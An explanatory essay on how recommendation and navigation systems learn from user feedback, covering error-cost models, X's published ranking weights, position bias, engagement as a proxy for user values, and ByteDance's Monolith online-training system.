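# How recommendation and navigation systems learn from their users, and why the method fails when errors are costly

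## What the feedback loop is and what it needs in order to work

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a deployed system acts, its operator records what users do, and the operator uses that record to change the system. Recommenders and navigation apps both rely on this cycle. A recommender chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for a particular user, as the Netflix home page and social network feeds do. A navigation app picks a few of the many routes between two places, orders them largely by estimated time of arrival (ETA), and revises the choice as traffic changes. Companies release both kinds of product knowing that some of the output will be wrong, then correct it using what users do, such as clicking, skipping a video, driving slowly or reporting a road closure.

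Recommendation and navigation systems learn from their users mainly because nobody can write down the right answers beforehand. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) described a service with more than 65 million members, who typically lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing. Recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours they streamed. Intuition was a poor guide to what would keep them watching. Of two lists of titles similar to the series *House of Cards*, people tended to favour the one that looked more relevant, which included the original version of the show. But when Netflix tested both on its members, the other list, which gave more weight to popular titles, did better.

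### Once round the loop

Take a viewer who opens a video app in the evening. The system gives each available video a score, an estimate of how relevant it is to this viewer at this moment, and displays the highest scorers. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study of such loops, writes the score as $R(u,i,t)$ for user $u$, item $i$ and time $t$. The list of $k$ recommendations is then

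$$K_{u,t} = \underset{i}{\text{top-}k}\; R(u,i,t).$$

The viewer plays one of the videos for forty minutes, or ignores them all and types something into the search box. The app logs the response, including the recommendations that the viewer passed over. Each logged response can become a label, the recorded outcome that engineers train a model to predict. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, separates explicit labels, such as a star rating that the user gives deliberately, from implicit ones, such as a click, a purchase or a view. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user. Netflix says on its help pages that its signals include the time of day, the device and how long someone watched a title.

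Training then adjusts the model until its predictions lie as close as possible to the labels. Chen and colleagues give the quantity to be made small, here in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D} \delta\big(f(u,i),\, r_{ui}\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of logged user–item pairs, $f(u,i)$ the prediction, $r_{ui}$ the label and $\delta$ a measure of the distance between them. Only logged pairs enter the sum. Since the previous version of the system largely determined which videos people saw, it also shaped the data for the next version. Chen and colleagues warn that biases can grow this way: popular items collect more clicks, and the clicks earn them more exposure.

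A retrained model must still pass tests before release. At Netflix in 2015, engineers first checked a candidate against stored viewing records and then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. The test usually lasted two to six months. If the new version won, it became the default; otherwise, engineers dropped or reworked it. If problems appear after release, a company can restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. The cycle repeats as viewers use the app again.

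In a navigation app, people supply most of the feedback by driving. Their phones send traces of position and speed, called probe data. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) explains that the company combines the speeds of thousands of phones moving around a city into a picture of live traffic and sends it back to the same phones. Every finished trip also gives the operator an actual travel time to compare with the forecast. Ordinary traffic keeps numbers such as the speed on a motorway at eight in the morning up to date. But the operator must also correct the map as streets close, roundabouts are built and bridges come down, and an error there may persist until somebody reports it.

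### A short history

The earliest systems depended on deliberate effort from users. Tapestry, an experimental mail system of the early 1990s, let readers attach their reactions to documents so that other people's filters could use them, a method its builders named collaborative filtering. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) automated collaborative filtering for netnews, the internet's discussion groups. Readers rated articles, and servers used the ratings to predict how much other readers would like the same articles, on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. Two years later the group formed Net Perceptions, a company whose technology Amazon used in its early product recommendations.

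Netflix turned the problem into a public contest in 2006. It released about 100 million star ratings and offered $1 million to whoever could improve the accuracy of its existing system by 10%. Amatriain (2013), writing from inside Netflix in *Big & Personal*, calls the contest's target a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Netflix wanted better recommendations, but it measured the root mean squared error of predicted ratings, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings.

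After a year, the leading team had spent more than 2,000 hours and blended 107 algorithms to achieve an 8.43% improvement. Netflix put the two best algorithms into its product. Their errors on the five-star scale were 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately, and 0.88 when blended. Netflix first had to rebuild the contest code, which could handle 100 million ratings when the company had more than 5 billion. The code also could not adapt as members added new ratings, which a feedback loop must do. The team that won the prize in 2009 combined hundreds of models to reach 10.06%. According to Amatriain, Netflix evaluated some of the new methods and found that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. By then the company had also started to look beyond star ratings. Streaming gave it a record of what people played, whereas in the DVD business a rating had been its main sign that a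 member had watched a film.

Traffic data also shifted from special sources to ordinary users. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, credits Yahoo with the first real-time traffic maps among the big search engines, in 2004, and reports that Microsoft used handheld GPS devices to develop a traffic model in 2007. In August 2009 Google extended its traffic layer to all US highways and main roads for which it had data. Much of the new coverage came from users' phones. Google acknowledged that useful results need a very large number of devices reporting their speeds. A single slow-moving phone might belong to someone looking for a parking space.

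### What an error costs before the fix

Every turn of the loop lets some errors through, and they do harm until a correction arrives. A rough model of that harm needs four quantities:

$$H = N \times e \times T \times h$$

Here $H$ is the expected harm before the fix, $N$ is the number of decisions the system makes per day, $e$ is the share that are wrong, $T$ is the number of days until the fix, and $h$ is the average harm per error.

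Suppose a hypothetical feed makes 1 million recommendations a day, 5% of them are bad, each bad one wastes 5 seconds, and the fix takes a day. The formula then gives 50,000 errors and 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours, lost across the whole audience. The loss is trivial for any one viewer, and the operator gets up to 50,000 examples of what to avoid.

Suppose a navigation app's map still shows a bridge that has collapsed. This example is invented, but drivers have died in real crashes that relatives or police linked to a navigation app's directions. The app suggests a route across the bridge to one driver a month, 1 in 20 of these drivers fails to notice the gap in time, and the map stays wrong for 24 months. Every suggestion is an error, so $e = 1$, and the harm per error is 0.05 crashes. The app makes only 24 errors in two years, fewer than the feed makes in its first minute, but they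 lead to $24 \times 0.05 = 1.2$ expected crashes.

An operator who watched only for crashes would also be slow to learn that the bridge is dangerous. The chance that the first twelve trips all end safely is $0.95^{12}$, about 54%, so the operator would more likely than not see no crashes in the first year.

This suggests a refinement, because $T$ is not really a separate quantity: it depends on how quickly errors turn into evidence. Suppose the operator needs $n$ recorded errors to notice a problem, a share $r$ of errors leaves a record, and the repair then takes $d$ days. The average wait for $n$ records is $n/(N e r)$ days, so

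$$T = \frac{n}{N e r} + d \qquad\text{and}\qquad H = \frac{n h}{r} + N e d h.$$

The first term of $H$ is the harm done before the operator discovers the problem, and it doesn't depend on $N$ or $e$. Rarer errors take longer to discover, but they do just as much harm before they are discovered. If the feed's engineers need 1,000 logged skips, and one bad recommendation in ten leads to a skip, the feed has to make 10,000 bad recommendations first, which takes about five hours and wastes some 14 hours of viewers' time in total. For the bridge, if only a crash alerts the operator, the harm is one crash. If one misdirected driver in ten reports the missing bridge, the expected harm falls to half a crash, and if every misdirected driver left a usable record, it would fall to a twentieth of a crash. The three bridge cases differ only in how many near misses the people who can edit the map learn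 about.

### Four conditions

Under this model, a company can reasonably release first and correct later only if each error does little harm, since $h$ multiplies both terms. The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), a handbook for product designers from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), contrasts a disliked song recommendation, which the listener can skip, with a fire alarm that stays silent during a fire, a failure that can kill people.

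Errors must also be frequent enough to measure. If a feed makes a million recommendations a day and the errors are independent, its operators can measure the error rate to within roughly 0.02 percentage points, so they can detect a rise from 5% to 5.1% within a day. Subtler effects need far more data. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculate that when about half of the members in a test keep their subscriptions, Netflix needs roughly 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Errors can be rare for each person if they are frequent across all users. Google PAIR can therefore list credit card fraud, which seldom happens to any one person but happens often across a large group, as a suitable problem for AI.

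The error also has to become visible soon. A viewer skips a dull video within seconds. But Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of the same handbook, describes "background errors", which neither the user nor the system detects, such as a wrong search result that the reader takes to be right. In the formula, $r$ is then close to zero, and the total harm done before the error is discovered grows without limit, however little harm each single error does. A late signal also increases the harm, because the delay adds directly to $T$.

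The last condition is that errors must be reversible. Adding up harms hides this condition because it treats every harm as a loss that later gains can offset. That is reasonable for wasted seconds, since a better feed tomorrow can make up for a worse one today, but not for an irrecoverable error, one whose harm no later correction can undo. A rollback restores the software to its earlier state, but it doesn't help a car that is already in the river. Switching the system off can also be unsafe. Google PAIR gives the example of a navigation system that stops giving directions to someone driving through unfamiliar streets in rush hour.

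A use is high-stakes when one or more of these conditions fails. The handbook sorts stakes mostly by subject, with entertainment and non-essential recommendations at the low end and health, safety and money at the high end. That is a sensible first guess, but a single product can have both low-stakes and high-stakes uses. A navigation app makes a low-stakes error when it predicts an arrival time four minutes too early, and a high-stakes one if it sends the car towards the missing bridge on the same drive. A failed condition may also make the loop run much more slowly without stopping it, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue about self-driving cars in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

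Google PAIR advises designers that AI is probably not better than fixed rules when a mistake does so much harm that getting the answer right slightly more often would not make up for it. Their example is a navigation guide that suggests an off-road route to save a few seconds. They give no figure for how harmful a mistake must be, but invented numbers show how easily a designer could miss the problem. If the shortcut saves 10 seconds but one car in 1,000 gets stuck for five hours, the delays add an average of 18 seconds per trip, which is more than the shortcut saves. Yet a trial of 100 drives would have about a 90% chance of finishing without a stuck car, in which case its log would record only time saved.

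## What clicks and viewing time tell a recommender, and what they get wrong

Ordinary bad recommendations in a social media feed meet all four conditions. They do little harm, happen often, show up quickly and are easy to reverse. But the operator records behaviour, and people click, watch and reply for many reasons besides wanting more of the same. Engineers can therefore misjudge what users want even when they train the system on billions of records.

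### The signals in the log

Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explain that they trained on watches rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or survey answers because YouTube had orders of magnitude more watches. For obscure videos, it had almost no explicit feedback.

Each time a recommender shows someone a post, it gets some implicit feedback, even if the viewer only scrolls past. Scrolling past is hard to interpret because the viewer may have disliked the post, read the same news elsewhere, or never looked that far down the screen. Viewing time is ambiguous too, since a long pause can mean that the viewer was fascinated, was reading slowly, or had put the phone down.

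Survey answers and the "not interested" button are easier to interpret because users direct them at the recommender, but few people answer surveys or press the button. Likes, replies and shares fall in between, because they are deliberate but directed at other people. Someone may like a cousin's post out of courtesy or reply to a stranger's post to insult him, and the feed's operator has to guess from such actions which post to show next.

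### From signals to a score

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its default "For You" feed, which makes it the best available example of how a company combines these signals. It published an earlier version of its ranking code in 2023. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the code for a new algorithm on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish it and update it every four weeks. A fuller version followed on 15 May.

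In the guide that accompanies the May code, X (2026) sets out the steps. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts with words the user has muted. A model called Phoenix then takes in the user's recent history and predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author, report it and so on. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from its sister company's Grok-1 model. The score of post $i$ for user $u$ is a weighted sum over the possible actions $a$:

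$$S(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i).$$

Helpful actions have positive weights $w_a$, and hostile actions have negative weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of a later release, counts about sixty predictions per post. According to the same reading, a typical request starts with a few thousand candidates, the ranking keeps 50, and 35 of those reach the screen.

X says that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That describes the probabilities, which Phoenix learns from behaviour and which further training can keep up to date. It doesn't describe the weights, because a model can learn from a log of replies how likely a reply is, but not how many likes a reply should be worth. People at X have to decide that, or at least choose which measure of success to tune the weights against.

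Outsiders could not see those decisions for the new algorithm at first. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that developers who examined the January code found the weights hidden, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported the complaint that the release did little to help anyone understand the live feed. X partly answered that complaint on 13 August by publishing the weights it was using. Most of the weights in the table below come from Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), and the weight for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The right-hand column gives examples of motives that cannot be ruled out from a log.

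| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | What else the action can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing by copied link | 20 | Passing the post round to mock it |
| Reply | 5 | Agreement, a question or an insult |
| Quoting the post | 5 | Holding it up to ridicule |
| Sending it in a private message | 5 | Warning a friend about it |
| Following the author | 4 | Keeping an eye on an opponent |
| Repost | 1 | Loyalty to the author |
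| Like | 0.5 | Courtesy |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | Curiosity that the post goes on to disappoint |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | Slow reading |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | A quarrel that began elsewhere |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | Boredom with the topic |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | Too many posts, none of them bad |
| Report | −234 | Disagreement |

Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X's engineers added a note to the code to explain this the day after some readers divided 234, the weight for a report, by 0.5, the weight for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If it were exactly a thousand times lower, and the viewer had probability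 $p$ of liking the post, the like would add $0.5p$ to the score and the report would subtract $0.234p$. The report would then affect the score less than half as much as the like, even though its weight is the largest in the table and the like's is one of the smallest. A weight reflects both how much X cares about an action and how rare the action is, so nobody can infer the company's priorities from the weight alone.

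Two posts with invented probabilities show how the sum behaves. A friend's photo of her garden has a 10% chance of a like from the viewer and a 1% chance of a reply. A provocation by a politician whom the viewer can't stand has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. On those two terms,

$$S_{\text{garden}} = 0.5 \times 0.10 + 5 \times 0.01 = 0.10, \qquad S_{\text{provocation}} = 0.5 \times 0.02 + 5 \times 0.05 = 0.26.$$

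The provocation ranks higher unless the negative terms lower its score by 0.16. Either a 0.37% chance that the viewer presses "not interested" or a 0.07% chance of a report would be enough. But the model has to learn those small probabilities from what annoyed people do. If most of them argue instead of pressing the button, the log will contain many replies but little sign of displeasure.

X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and none keeps less than 25%. These figures fit the rule $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{k}$, where $k$ is the number of the author's posts already placed. A final step spreads similar posts apart. Phoenix scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so X has to build any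 preference about the overall mix of the feed into these later steps.

Even the August release omits the live probabilities that the weights multiply. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, notes that X published Phoenix's architecture without the numbers that the live model has learned. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system themselves. This checks that the code works, but without the live probabilities they can't recompute an actual post's score. X also withholds the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, citing TechCrunch, reports the company's explanation that spammers would use them to get around the rules.

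The weights have also changed. According to Mick's reading in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a social media thread that nobody at X has confirmed, the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a release later in the autumn. The weight on a like rose too, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times, although Mick presents the change as a harsher penalty.

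### Position bias

People can only click on items they notice, and they look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so an item's clicks depend partly on where the system put it. Because of this position bias, a model trained on raw clicks will learn to repeat the previous system's ordering.

The usual way to describe it splits the probability of a click into two factors. If $p_k$ is the chance that the viewer looks at position $k$, and $a_i$ is the appeal of item $i$, meaning the chance that someone who looks at it will click, then

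$$P(\text{click on } i \text{ at } k) = p_k \, a_i.$$

Suppose a system shows item A first and item B fifth, 1,000 times each. Every viewer looks at the first position but only 20% look at the fifth, so about 200 people see B. If A gets 100 clicks and B gets 40, A's appeal is $100/1{,}000 = 0.10$ and B's is $40/200 = 0.20$. Based on raw clicks, the system ranks A above B, even though people who see B are twice as likely to click.

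Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2017), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, built this correction into the training of ranking systems. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, counts each click $1/p_k$ times, where the propensity $p_k$ is the chance that the user saw the item. A click on B then counts five times and a click on A once. For $n$ showings of an item, with $c_j = 1$ if showing $j$ led to a click and 0 if not, the estimate of its appeal is

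$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{c_j}{p_{k_j}}.$$

It is right on average because the propensity cancels: the expected value of each term is $p_k a_i / p_k = a_i$.

The correction makes B's estimate noisier, because each of its 40 clicks counts five times, which magnifies chance variation. Its standard error, a measure of the typical chance deviation, is about 0.03, against about 0.01 for A. The result also depends on knowing the propensities. If 40% of viewers had looked at the fifth position, B's appeal would be $0.04/0.4 = 0.10$, the same as A's, and if half of them had looked, B would be the worse item.

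An operator can measure the propensities by randomly swapping the items at positions one and five for a small share of users. The same items then appear in both positions equally often, so any difference in clicks comes from the positions, and the ratio of clicks at position five to clicks at position one gives $p_5/p_1$. Joachims and colleagues did this on a search engine for scientific papers, and its users preferred the corrected ranking to one trained on the same clicks without correction. Each swap gives some users a slightly worse list so that the operator can learn from their clicks, a trade-off known as exploration. X also explores, and can lift a post that few people have seen to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, where a lack of likes may only mean that most people stopped scrolling before they reached it.

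Position bias seems to depend on trust as well as visibility. In a 2005 eye-tracking study, Joachims and other colleagues secretly reversed the order of search results, and their student volunteers still favoured the links near the top, apparently because they trusted the search engine to put the best ones there. Correcting for whether users looked at a result does not remove the effect of this trust. The correction also cannot be applied to items the system never shows, since $p_k$ is then zero.

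### Engagement as a proxy

Even a perfect correction for position would give the operator only the true chance that a person who sees a post will click on it or reply to it. Operators use engagement, the sum of such actions, as a proxy for what people value. But people can reply out of anger as well as interest, and reweighting by position can't separate the two.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the proxy differs from users' values on X. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active users in the United States, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to match the national population. Each participant completed a standard psychological survey that scores 19 values, from humility to hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the participant's "Following"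 feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user has chosen, and from the "For You" feed. The researchers scored the posts on the same 19 values and compared the scores with the survey answers.

The posts available from followed accounts reflected what participants said they valued, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify a post the further it was from those values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the paper as reporting an overall negative correlation between a post's amplification and its fit with participants' values. The press accounts give the direction of the correlation but not its size. If it is weak, the result is less alarming, because the feed would still contain many posts that participants agree with.

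Replies seem to explain much of the gap. They made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions, but replying was how people engaged with content that clashed with their values. Epstein told 404 Media that there was "some evidence" that the algorithm learned more from replies than from actions users took more often. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, who replied to posts they disagreed with and then received more of them. Epstein would not guess why. X may carry more right-wing posts for Democrats to object to, or Democrats may be more willing to argue.

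Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary, says more broadly that users tend to engage more with content they disagree with than with content they like. The detail about replies is a better guide, because participants mostly liked and reposted things that suited them. An operator that learned only from likes would have formed a rather different picture of their preferences.

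The study is observational, so it provides only limited evidence about cause. Unlike the "Following" feed, the "For You" feed brings in posts from strangers, reorders posts, and learns from every kind of action. To isolate the effect of replies, X would have to change the weight on replies for a random group of users and compare their feeds with everyone else's. The data also come from 2024, before X introduced the Grok-based ranking system it published in 2026. The newer system still gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, partly because replies are rarer.

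An audit of Twitter before it was renamed supports the same conclusion. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the engagement ranking with a chronological feed, using an analysis plan they had fixed in advance. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side.

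The evidence is less settled on which values gain from engagement ranking. In the 715-user study, described in a first-person account in Fast Company Middle East, the feed was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that engagement feeds favour individualistic values. These findings don't fit together easily, but they measure different things. The first is about how ranking changes the mix of available posts, while the 2025 experiment added up the values present in the finished feed.

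All of this work takes what people say they value as the standard, and a defender of engagement can object that people flatter themselves in surveys. Someone who asks for documentaries and watches quiz shows may simply like quiz shows. Netflix's *House of Cards* test supports the objection, because the list that looked more relevant did worse with members. The strongest reply is that people, when asked, can distinguish what they value from what they engage with. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the news posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed would put first. They said they wanted high-quality news and often engaged with poor posts anyway. They also judged the feed as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. A click on one post cannot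 show what balance they want among the other thirty-four.

### How YouTube and Facebook changed their targets

YouTube first favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Goodrow (2021), writing as a YouTube executive in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, recalls that views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it believed viewers were getting more out of the videos they did watch.

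Covington and colleagues describe how they built watch time into the ranking model. They trained it to tell clicked from unclicked showings, but weighted each clicked one by the time the viewer then spent watching. With $N$ showings, $k$ clicks and watch times $T_1, \dots, T_k$, the odds that such a model learns are

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_j}{N-k} \;\approx\; E[T],$$

where $E[T]$ is the expected watch time per showing. The approximation holds when clicks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people click on a video with a lurid thumbnail and leave after 20 seconds, while 40 of 1,000 click on a lecture and stay for ten minutes. The thumbnail wins easily on clicks. On watch time it earns 2 seconds per showing against the lecture's 24.

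Watch time can also mislead, because people can spend an hour on something and wish they hadn't. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to give a video they had watched one to five stars. Goodrow says the company counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as valued watch time. Because most viewers never see or answer a survey, YouTube trained a model to predict the answers they would have given, and tested it on real answers held back from training. The model can estimate satisfaction for every video, but for most viewers it has to do so from the behaviour that YouTube had stopped trusting as a measure, and it learns how from the minority who answer surveys.

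In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", arguing that talking with friends was better for people than passive viewing. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the *Wall Street Journal* later published the internal points system, which resembles X's table. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty, with more if the people involved were close.

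Facebook's researchers soon found that the new weights rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract long comments. Publishers and politicians noticed too. In Poland, one party's social media team told the company that it had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative in response to the change. The weights therefore affect what people write as well as which existing posts are selected, and the proxy gets worse as people learn what scores well and write to suit it.

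The company later reversed parts of the scheme. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active on the site. In that instance, using the proxy had done harm without increasing engagement. Facebook has since given much more of the feed to recommended posts from accounts users do not follow.

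### Do surveys, negative signals and controls help?

Platforms respond to criticism of engagement by pointing to the other signals they have added. X's ranking formula includes four kinds of negative feedback, and its feed has a slot for a survey. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* approves of the heavy weight on "not interested" in the formula that Twitter published in 2023, because it lets users improve their feeds by taking a little time to teach the system what they don't want. It also says that more explicit and intuitive controls would be better.

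X has also changed how it treats replies. After Epstein's study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, conceded that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that spread by making people angry. He said X had since given that prediction "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, and ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The boost in the published code is smaller. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, raising it fourfold to 20, when an original post comes from someone the user follows who also follows them back.

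In the invented example, that is enough to reverse the order. The garden photo's score rises from 0.10 to $0.05 + 20 \times 0.01 = 0.25$. If the viewer doesn't follow the politician, his post's score drops to $0.75 \times 0.26 = 0.195$. So the mechanism could plausibly do what Bier says it does, but his figure for the size of the effect is a company's claim about its own product, with no published experiment to support it. The change also doesn't reduce the weight given to an angry reply to a stranger.

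A more direct approach would be to stop counting replies that the poster solicited. Mick reports that X now has labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that a labelled post is supposed to get no credit for those actions. The public code is missing one of the switches this rule needs, so outsiders can't tell whether it is in force.

Independent tests of user controls have been discouraging. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, recruited more than 20,000 YouTube users and gave them a browser extension with a button to reject a video. Mozilla randomly assigned each user's extension to pass rejections on to YouTube through one of its controls, or not to pass them on at all, then counted how many similar videos YouTube recommended later. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations and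 "not interested" only 11%. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately leave whole topics and viewpoints in place to avoid creating echo chambers. YouTube may have changed the controls in the four years since, but Mozilla's random assignment is still a good way to test them.

Researchers have also tried ranking posts by something other than engagement. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, but they also contained less from the other political side, which may reinforce echo chambers. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, participants chose which values their feed should promote, and a language model labelled each post for the values it expressed. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. This is strong evidence that ranking by engagement had not been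 promoting the chosen values, but not that it works against them. The paper also reports that the chosen values became more prominent, which was almost guaranteed because the same labels produced the ranking and measured the result.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025, *Science*) ran a longer field experiment that looked for effects on people, not only on feeds. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to alter the X feeds of 1,256 Americans without X's involvement. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents and to democratic norms became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect is modest, but it came from reordering posts that were already in people's feeds.

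Companies can run such tests on a far larger scale, but they may not adopt a better signal if it reduces use of their product. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) of the *New York Times* described a Facebook project in which the company surveyed users on whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict the answers, and demoted posts that users were predicted to call bad. Users saw fewer such posts but also opened Facebook less often. The company approved a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

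The simplest control is the option to switch the ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested it on X over seven weeks in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. According to Nature Asia (2026), people moved to the algorithmic feed used the platform more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people the other way had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. The researchers conclude that the effects persist after the ranking is switched off. A plausible reason is that the chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, and users who switch to it still follow the accounts they found through the algorithmic feed.

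## How a recommender is updated and tested on its users

Even after engineers choose the signals and their weights, a recommender needs updating because its predictions go out of date. Someone who watched baking videos all weekend may want football on Monday, and the videos on offer change by the hour. Engineers call this concept drift. Many companies deal with it through online training, updating a model continuously from live data instead of retraining it on a stored batch. They also keep changing the system's design, and they test changes on some of their users to see what helps.

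### One click through Monolith

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system called Monolith for online training. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in enough detail to follow one click from the screen into the model and back.

Suppose a viewer taps on a cooking video. The system ranked that video using features, which are facts about the viewer, the video and the moment. It sends the features to one log and the tap to another, with the same request key on both. The two records can arrive in any order, so a program called the joiner uses the key to pair them. The joiner keeps recent features in memory and older ones on disk, because some actions, such as a purchase, may come days later and memory could not hold all the features for that long. The pair becomes a training example made up of the features and the label "clicked".

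Most videos on the screen get no tap, so examples without a click would swamp the rest. Monolith therefore trains on only a sample of them, which makes clicks look more common than they are, and corrects the prediction afterwards. If $s$ is the share of unclicked examples that it keeps, $p'$ the click probability that the model learns and $p$ the true one, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} + \ln s.$$

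With 50 clicks in 1,000 showings and $s = 0.1$, the model trains on 50 clicked and 95 unclicked examples and learns a click probability of 34%. Dividing the odds by ten corrects this to 5%.

A training server reads the example, compares the model's prediction with the label and adjusts the model's parameters. Most of the parameters are in embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user or one video. The rest are weights used in every prediction. The tap on the cooking video changes the embeddings of that viewer and that video, and slightly changes the shared weights.

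The viewer doesn't benefit until the change reaches the serving model, a separate copy that answers users' requests. Because the whole model takes up several terabytes, the system tracks which embeddings have changed since the last transfer and sends only those, about once a minute. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes. The shared weights change much more slowly, so the system sends them once a day, when traffic is lowest. The serving model combines fresh embeddings with shared weights that may be a day old, and the engineers noticed no conspicuous loss from the mismatch.

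### How much freshness is worth

To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues replayed seven days of ad clicks published by Criteo, an advertising company. They trained a model on the first five days, then fed it the last two in chunks. For each chunk, they copied the latest parameters to the serving model, scored its predictions on that chunk, and only then used the chunk for training.

The score was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked example above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

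| Time between updates | Average AUC, online training | Average AUC, batch training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

With half-hourly updates, the model ordered 37 more pairs correctly out of every 10,000 than the batch-trained model did. Updating every five hours gave about two-thirds of that gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly added only 2 pairs per 10,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but the gains were shrinking, and they tested nothing shorter than half an hour in the replay.

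They also ran an A/B test on one of ByteDance's live advertising models. Online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. The paper doesn't explain what the percentages are relative to. If they are relative to the AUC itself, an AUC of 70 would have risen to about 80 or more, over 20 times the gain in the replay. The improvement also depends on how stale the batch model was. The test is good evidence that fresh data helped this model, but weak evidence of how much other systems would gain.

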